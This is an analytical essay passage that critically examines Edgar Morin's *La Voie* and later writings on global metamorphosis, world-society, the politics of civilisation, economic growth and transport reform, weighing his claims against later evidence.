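Morin hopes that a world-society will emerge that includes nation states without abolishing them. He thinks this is vital because history since the first states has been a history of wars, and once states own weapons of annihilation, continuing it leads to the near-destruction of humanity. So he thinks people need a "meta-history". Francis Fukuyama, the American political scientist, had suggested that liberal democracy might be the final form of government. Morin replies that only the history of wars is exhausted, not the human capacity to create.

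In Florence he had said that such a society has its hardware but still lacks the software, chiefly law, authority and a sense of shared fate. In *La Voie* he adds the few scattered pieces of software he can find, including the concept of crimes against humanity, an international court with limited powers and a movement for another kind of globalisation. He also sees the UN's specialised agencies as embryonic institutions. There is still far to go, since the United States, China and Russia have never joined the International Criminal Court.

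Morin grants that Europe has gone further than the rest of the world in limiting national sovereignty, but in Florence he thought its common currency much more successful than its parliament or its diplomacy. The European Union is a better model for his purpose than the butterfly, because its members have remained nations while giving up some of their powers to common institutions. They did this after a catastrophe, but the process looks more like gradual repair than metamorphosis, since it took decades of treaties that were often concerned with coal, steel and tariffs rather than the fate of humanity.

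### Between collapse and metamorphosis

If repairs can accumulate, the first premise is incomplete. Morin's wording also varies. In *La Voie*, the failing system either "degrades, disintegrates" or changes, but the conclusion omits degradation. In Rabat, Morin distinguished three outcomes: the system regresses and becomes more barbarous, disintegrates into a new kind of chaos, or produces a metasystem.

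Regression can last for centuries. The Byzantine Empire lost Syria and Egypt, its richest provinces, within about ten years around 640, but survived for another 800 years in a smaller and poorer form. A failing system can also be partly repaired. After the crash of 1929, Western governments insured bank deposits and built up pensions and unemployment benefits, and capitalism neither disintegrated nor became unrecognisable.

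Morin's answer to the second example is that those governments had the power to repair their economies, while the world has no government and the problems on his list cross every border. He accepts that people can correct some ills but thinks they cannot even slow the technical and economic surge that is carrying the planet towards disaster. This argument is strong for climate change and nuclear weapons, where one large country can undo much of what the others achieve. It is weaker for famine, which governments and relief agencies often prevent. The treaty that protects the ozone layer also shows that states can sometimes repair a global problem without a higher authority.

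The dichotomy between the abyss and metamorphosis therefore fails. This matters in practice because the dichotomy makes modest repairs look like a distraction. Morin even writes in his conclusion that only metamorphosis could improve the world. This contradicts his own examples, since the same book praises orchestras for poor children in Venezuela and a youth centre in a Rio favela, which already improve part of the world.

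Morin could defend the premise by defining "metamorphosis" more broadly. In Rabat he counts the passage from feudal to modern Europe as a metamorphosis, although it took centuries and involved countless conflicts and partial changes. By that standard, a long series of successful repairs would also count in retrospect. The premise would then be hard to deny, but mostly because "metamorphosis" would mean any large change that turned out to work.

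### A destination nobody can describe

Morin insists that no one can foresee the form of the new society. Hunter-gatherers could not have imagined cities, writing or cosmic gods, and people today are equally unable to imagine a world-society. Nguyen The complained that *La Voie* was missing both "the carrot and the stick", because Morin does not describe in any detail either the catastrophe or what humanity might reach instead.

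Morin has an answer to the complaint about the goal. He considers it evident that nobody can define the new system before the transformation that will generate it, so one can only indicate that a change of course is necessary. This is a fair point about prediction, since a detailed blueprint would probably be wrong. As a former Communist, Morin also had reason to distrust blueprints.

A direction can also guide action, as long as people can tell whether a given step goes the right way. Morin gives more guidance on this than his word "inconceivable" suggests. He says that a world-society would contain the existing nations, regulate the economy, protect the biosphere and prevent wars. This describes what the society must do, though not what it would look like, so people can judge that a working disarmament treaty is a step forward and a new arms race a step back. But it doesn't help when the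 aims conflict, for example when an authority strong enough to prevent wars might also threaten the nations it is supposed to protect.

Morin's models of metamorphosis don't help either, because no one in them was trying to bring about the result. Caterpillars don't plan to become butterflies, and the first farmers didn't set out to create states. Morin wants people to prepare a metamorphosis deliberately, which would be new.

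It is more doubtful whether events could ever show Morin to be wrong. If civilisation collapses, he called that probable. If it recovers, the recovery can count as the metamorphosis, and if it struggles on for another century, the metamorphosis may still be coming. He sets no date and names no sign that would count as failure. He can still claim that metamorphosis is possible, since it is always hard to refute a claim that something is merely possible, but such a claim can't also serve as a finding about how failing systems behave.

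### Post-humanity

Morin ends *La Voie* with a "post-conclusion", "Beyond the Way", in which he asks about possible futures and says he is not predicting them. Some are technical, such as nuclear fusion, artificial bacteria, computers with biological qualities and autonomous robots, perhaps even androids. In others, people go to Mars or, when the Sun cools, to other habitable planets. The most radical concern human nature: closer symbiosis with machines and computers, implants that improve the brain, genetic modification, and long life without ageing.

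Morin thinks that these last changes together would produce a "post-humanity". It would continue humanity, as *Homo sapiens* continued earlier stages of human evolution, but would also break with it. If people stopped ageing, they would have to limit births almost entirely to replacing those who died in accidents. He would keep and improve the ability to join reason and passion, the very underdeveloped ability to understand other people, and the ability to love. He is warier about what to leave behind because, he says, genius is often close to madness, and illness and misfortune have driven people to create great works of art. No post-humanity would be perfect or immortal, because accidents, bacteria and viruses would remain.

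Nguyen The found this ending biased towards technology. He compared its merging of humans and machines to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, and to the "singularity" of the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with superhuman machine intelligence. He objected that Morin does not link this merging to growth in wisdom or ethics. The techniques Morin lists are similar, but the objection is unfair, since two of the three abilities he wants to improve are understanding others and loving them. Morin also doesn't promise that any of it will go well. He wants reforms to begin now, so that the powers humanity has created do not enslave or destroy it.

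In 2011 Morin still treated these prospects as separate from metamorphosis, writing that a planetary disaster would wipe out the possibility of metamorphosis and "also" these prospects, for several centuries at least. A year later, in Rabat, he connected the two. He described the internet as an artificial nervous system that could link all of humanity, and counted it among the things that favour metamorphosis. But he also warned that communication is not understanding and that computing gives dictatorships unprecedented control over individuals.

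Morin later used "metamorphosis" for technical change as well. In *Penser global*, he says that the biological, technical and computing metamorphosis needs above all an ethical, cultural and social metamorphosis to regulate and guide it. De Vulpian and Dupoux-Couturier chose this sentence as an epigraph for *Homo sapiens à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle* (2019). Morin had been hoping for the ethical, cultural and social metamorphosis, while the technical one is already under way and needs no reformer to start it.

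## The reforms Morin proposed for thought, politics and the economy

Most of *La Voie* concerns the ethical, cultural and social change that Morin hoped for. He gives 12 chapters to politics, three to thought and education, six to society and seven to personal life. Their subjects range from water and criminal justice to old age and death. Morin insists that each reform will fail if people attempt it without the others, because new politics requires new thinking, which requires new schools, which can change only through politics.

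Morin probably means that a reform goes further when others accompany it. Taken literally, this circle would prevent any reform from starting, yet he praises many that have started. In *La Vía para el futuro de la humanidad*, Pérez Flores (2012) picks out one of his examples, Marinaleda, an Andalusian village of 2,700 people where a farming cooperative employs most of the villagers at equal wages. This local initiative worked because politicians also acted. The cooperative needed land, which the villagers got only after years of occupations, when the regional government took over 1,200 hectares of a duke's estate in 1991.

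### Thought and schools

Morin thinks that universities divide knowledge into isolated subjects and teach people to reduce complex things to one of their parts. In his Rabat lecture, he said that biologists study the brain and psychologists study the mind, but no school subject covers what it means to be human.

Biofuels show how separate disciplines can hide a global problem. Morin, Gonod and Paskua (2009) point out in *Manifeste pour la métamorphose du monde* that policies on energy and hunger may conflict. An energy specialist can calculate how much oil a crop replaces, and an agronomist how much food its field no longer produces. Both may have their figures right, but neither set of figures shows that drivers now compete with hungry people for the same maize. When food prices soared in 2007 and 2008, American distillers were turning roughly a quarter of the country's maize into ethanol.

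Morin and colleagues want schools to teach pupils how knowledge goes wrong, including the errors that come from the brain and culture. Pupils would also learn to place partial knowledge within global problems and to understand other people, and they would study the human condition and their common identity as inhabitants of the Earth. Much of this comes from a text Morin wrote for UNESCO in 1999. Nguyen The reports that medical students would take courses in sociology, civilisations and complexity.

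Specialists can reply that they discovered most of the global problems. In 1974, for example, two chemists worked out that gases from spray cans could destroy ozone. Morin can fairly answer that climate research joins several sciences, as does ecology, which he admires for that reason. But governments have had climate reports that combine several sciences since 1990, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by well over half since then. Morin himself lists "enormous economic interests" among the obstacles. Better schools would not remove those interests, and children who start school under a new curriculum will not be old enough to run ministries for several decades.

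### A politics of humanity without a world government

Morin calls policy on the scale of the planet the "politics of humanity". He would start from a reformed United Nations and create bodies with real power to prevent wars, beginning with gradual disarmament, and to apply vital ecological and economic rules. In Florence he had asked for an authority for the biosphere with the power to decide, and for another to protect cultures from commerce. *La Voie* adds a world water agency with its own tribunal. Morin says this would not amount to a world government, because the new bodies would represent the nations and deal only with problems vital to all of them.

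The distinction is real but small. A biosphere authority that could order a country to close its coal plants would govern that country in one important respect, and one without that power would resemble the environmental conferences that Morin complains about. President Chirac had made a milder proposal at a conference in Paris in February 2007, when he called for a stronger UN environment organisation. Eight months later Morin discussed the attempt before French deputies, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Edgard Morin, sociologue et philosophe* (2007). He said that India, China and Russia were reluctant because they saw no reason to accept restrictions when other countries had already developed. He proposed offering them renewable energy instead of imposing energy savings.

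This was shrewd. *La Voie* goes further and proposes giving poor countries free wind turbines and solar plants. Solar power did spread, but more through profit, one of Morin's four uncontrolled engines, than through gifts. It spread mainly because Chinese manufacturers competed until panels became very cheap. Pakistan alone imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024.

Morin also wants a planetary civic service, in which young people from rich countries would help populations in need instead of doing military service. France had already suspended conscription, so the civic service would have had little to replace there. He doesn't say whether it would be compulsory or who would train the volunteers, and a village without a clinic needs a nurse more than an untrained volunteer. Morin believes every culture has something to teach, so an exchange in both directions would suit his argument better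 than sending help only from rich countries. Nguyen The found that some of the book's generalities overlook particular situations, and the civic service is a good example.

Morin himself raised the most serious objection when he conceded in Florence that no institution was able to propose such a politics, let alone impose it. He called states "immature" because each claims absolute sovereignty and refuses any authority above it. The 2009 manifesto offers a partial reply, that a single nation could begin and serve as an example, with the European Union and Latin America the most likely to follow. This could work for schools or city centres, but it is much less promising for disarmament or finance, where a country that goes first may put itself at a disadvantage.

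### A politics of civilisation

Morin's programme for life within Westernised societies is the "politics of civilisation", which would keep the best of Western civilisation and counter its harms. He had the idea in 1994 and published a book on it with the political scientist Sami Naïr in 1997. Morin wants it to restore solidarity, reconnect people with their roots, make life more convivial, and strengthen morality against irresponsibility. It would bring cafés, bakeries and post offices back to villages, pedestrianise city centres, and return railways and hospitals to the public sector.

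Morin thinks people already resist the harms, but often in ways that help the system continue. They escape at weekends, keep pets and take tranquillisers. They can pay in advance for a week at Club Méditerranée, where they live in a community without money. A politics of civilisation would encourage and connect these forms of resistance until they began to change ordinary life.

Morin accepted that a government can't make neighbours like one another, even if it can reopen a post office. In 2007, he told the deputies that politics cannot give people happiness and can at most create conditions in which they are less unhappy.

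### Finance, cooperatives and what should grow

Morin and colleagues propose a permanent "economic security council" to regulate the world economy and control financial speculation, but they don't say what instruments it would use. A few days after they published the manifesto, the G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules but relies on each country to apply them. Banks now have to hold more capital than before the 2008 crash, so states can tighten financial rules somewhat without a world authority, though it is unclear whether this will be enough for the next crash.

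The local reforms would create a "plural economy" in which cooperatives, mutual societies, fair trade, microcredit and local currencies grow alongside ordinary companies. One such currency is the eusko, used in the French Basque Country. A customer changes one euro for one eusko and spends it at a member business. The business can spend it at another member or change it back into euros for a 5 per cent fee, which gives it a small incentive to keep the money in the region.

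Nguyen The rightly complained that Morin's only proposal on money was local currencies, and that he said nothing about accounting, indicators or what money is. The eusko, a local currency in the French Basque Country, is backed by euros, and only a few million are in circulation. Such a currency may help a local baker, but it does nothing about the speculation that Morin blames for the 2008 crisis.

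Morin's best-known economic proposal is to stop arguing about whether the economy should grow and to ask which parts of it should. His lists in *La Voie* and in Rabat come to roughly this:

| | Should grow | Should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Public transport, rail freight | Private car traffic, lorries |
| Food | Farm and organic produce | Industrialised food |
| Goods | Durable and repairable products | Throwaway products |
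| Trade | Cooperatives, direct sales, fair trade | The power of supermarkets and other middlemen |
| Other | Services, green energy | Waste and compulsive consumption |

In Rabat, Morin proposed a ban on products that manufacturers design to fail after a few years. France made this practice an offence in 2015.

The lists are less reliable where Morin treats "local" as a synonym for "better". He told the deputies in 2007 that bringing lamb from New Zealand to France uses a lot of fuel and causes a lot of pollution. But ships use little fuel per tonne of meat. Caroline Saunders and colleagues at Lincoln University in New Zealand calculated in 2006 that New Zealand lamb sold in Britain caused about a quarter of the carbon dioxide emissions of British lamb, even including the voyage. New Zealanders had an obvious interest in that result, and farms vary a great deal, but distance is still a poor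 guide to how much a food harms the environment.

### The case of the car

Morin gives no source for his warning that China would have 1.1 billion cars at the American rate of three for every four people. The American environmentalist Lester Brown had published the same figures in 2005, as a projection for 2031 that assumed 1.45 billion Chinese. The population has since peaked at just over 1.4 billion, which would mean about 1.05 billion cars. The accompanying world total of 800 million was out of date by 2011, because the number of cars, lorries and buses had passed a billion in 2010. It reached about 1.6 billion by 2020. China had 353 million such vehicles at the end of 2024, one for every four people, or about a third of the number in the warning.

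Morin told the deputies that the car was one of the finest inventions of the twentieth century, but that some drivers were "intoxicated" and wasted enormous amounts of time in traffic. He proposed making more electric and hybrid cars, expanding high-speed rail and canals, carrying lorries on trains, and reducing private traffic. Cities would build car parks around their edges and give their centres to pedestrians, as Freiburg and Tübingen in Germany have done.

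Morin is stricter about countries that have not fully adopted Western habits, writing that public transport and bicycles can and must replace the car there. On the same page he wants every region of the world to produce more clean cars, but he doesn't explain how this fits with replacing the car in those countries.

He also suggests that people could walk, cycle or take a bus instead of making car journeys of up to three kilometres, which make up half the total. This would make streets quieter, but it would save much less than half the fuel. If the short journeys average 1.5 kilometres and the others 20, replacing every short one would cut the distance driven by only 7 per cent.

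China has since expanded much of what Morin wanted to grow. It had about 48,000 kilometres of high-speed railway by the end of 2024, and nearly half the new cars sold there that year were electric or plug-in hybrids. Yet the number of cars has more than tripled since 2011. Good trains gave people another way to travel but did not make them give up their cars. To shrink something, a government usually has to limit it, as the city of Beijing has done since 2011 by rationing number plates through a lottery. Morin says little about such limits in his list, perhaps because they are unpopular.

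Shrinking an industry also puts people out of work. Kirstetter (2026), in *Face à la Chine, adapter l'industrie automobile*, puts employment in the car industry at more than 13 million and asks how Europe can save the industry from Chinese competition. He hopes light electric vehicles will combine environmental and other benefits. They would be an improvement, but electric cars need parking spaces too, so the loss of land Morin warned about would remain even if every car ran on solar power.

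### Between degrowth and green growth

Morin called the choice between green growth and degrowth too simple. Supporters of green growth think economies can keep growing while doing less damage. Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to deliberately use less energy and material, even if national income falls as a result. Morin's position is close to what the economist Jeroen van den Bergh named "a-growth" in 2011, meaning indifference to whether total income rises or falls.

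Morin's rule doesn't determine whether total income rises or falls. If the sectors he wants to shrink make up 60 per cent of an economy and contract by 3 per cent a year, while the others expand by 5 per cent, total income rises by 0.2 per cent. If the shrinking sectors make up 70 per cent, it falls by 0.6 per cent. Governments can't be as indifferent to this as Morin is, because they pay pensions and debts out of total income. Morin and colleagues admit that countries with ageing populations can't wait for growth to return before they deal with pensions, but they don't say who would pay.

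The evidence partly supports both camps. Britain has roughly halved its territorial greenhouse gas emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown by more than two-thirds. But Andrew Fanning and Kate Raworth, writing in *Nature* in 2025, tracked 35 social and ecological indicators from 2000 to 2022 and found that ecological damage had worsened while world income more than doubled. The richest fifth of countries, with 15 per cent of the world's people, caused more than 40 per cent of the yearly excess over safe ecological limits.

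Fanning and Raworth show that the world as a whole has not separated growth from damage, but they do not show that it cannot. Their findings fit Morin's rule fairly well, since rich countries have the most to shrink and poor ones still need more of many things. But anyone applying the rule has to check the total damage as well as the list of sectors, because an economy can grow in all the approved ways and still use too much.

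### From the margins to the Way

Since no institution can impose the programme, Morin relies on it spreading from below, as Christianity and modern science did, from a few little-noticed people. Capitalism, another of his examples, lived as a parasite on feudal societies until it broke them up with the help of kings. Today's equivalents would be the many existing local initiatives whose organisers don't know of one another. In El País, Morin wanted people to identify, record and compare these initiatives, then combine them into paths of reform that would develop together and join to form the Way.

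The movements he cites spread because they offered newcomers something they wanted, such as salvation, profit or reliable knowledge, and none of them grew out of an inventory. Contact between groups also mattered, since Paul kept in touch with distant churches by letter. A register might therefore help a good idea spread, but it could not make the idea attractive.

Yves Cochet, then a Green deputy, raised two sharper objections at the 2007 hearing. He said that a change of civilisation is slow while the ecological danger is urgent, and that governments water down ideas from the margins into "lukewarm" ecology. Morin replied that there was now a race between disaster and the human capacity to prevent it, and that catastrophes would make people more aware. His reply partly answers the first objection, though it relies on terrible events to speed up change, and it hardly addresses the second.

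Less than three months later, what Cochet had described happened to Morin's own phrase. In his televised New Year message on 31 December 2007, President Nicolas Sarkozy said that France needed a "politics of civilisation". Morin did not rule out that Sarkozy might change direction, but saw little sign of it. On 8 January Sarkozy used the phrase again and announced that the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Amartya Sen would look for better measures of progress than national income. Their commission reported in 2009 and agreed with much of what Morin had said about statistics. But Sarkozy, who had campaigned on the slogan "work more to earn more", never adopted the rest of Morin's programme.

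*La Voie* had more than 100,000 readers in France by late 2012, according to Pérez Flores. The planned second volume does not seem to have appeared, and Morin was still saying in Rabat in 2012 that nobody recorded the local initiatives. Other people did part of this work, but did not create the continuing register he had in mind. The journalist Bénédicte Manier described citizens' projects from many countries in *Un million de révolutions tranquilles* (2012), and more than a million people in France saw *Demain* (2015), a documentary on the same theme.

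In June 2020 Morin made the case for his reforms again in *Changeons de voie* ("Let's Change Course"), written with Sabah Abouessalam, which draws lessons from the Covid-19 pandemic. *Cambiemos de vía* (Paidós, 2020), the publisher's sheet for the Spanish edition, presents the pandemic as a worldwide polycrisis. In April Morin had told Truong (2020), in *Cette crise nous pousse à nous interroger sur notre mode de vie*, that he had expected a chain of catastrophes but not a viral one. Nguyen The had asked in 2011 for a few detailed disaster scenarios, and someone who worked through one for an epidemic would have asked how many masks France had. Morin had partly addressed this problem in *La Voie*, where he argued that countries able to supply their own basic needs would survive a disaster better. In 2020 he counted medical supplies as well as food among those needs.

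Morin hoped that lockdown would also cure people of compulsive travel and shopping, though he warned that this would take other incentives. By 2024 global air traffic was higher than in 2019. In January 2024 he wrote that it now seemed too late to change course.
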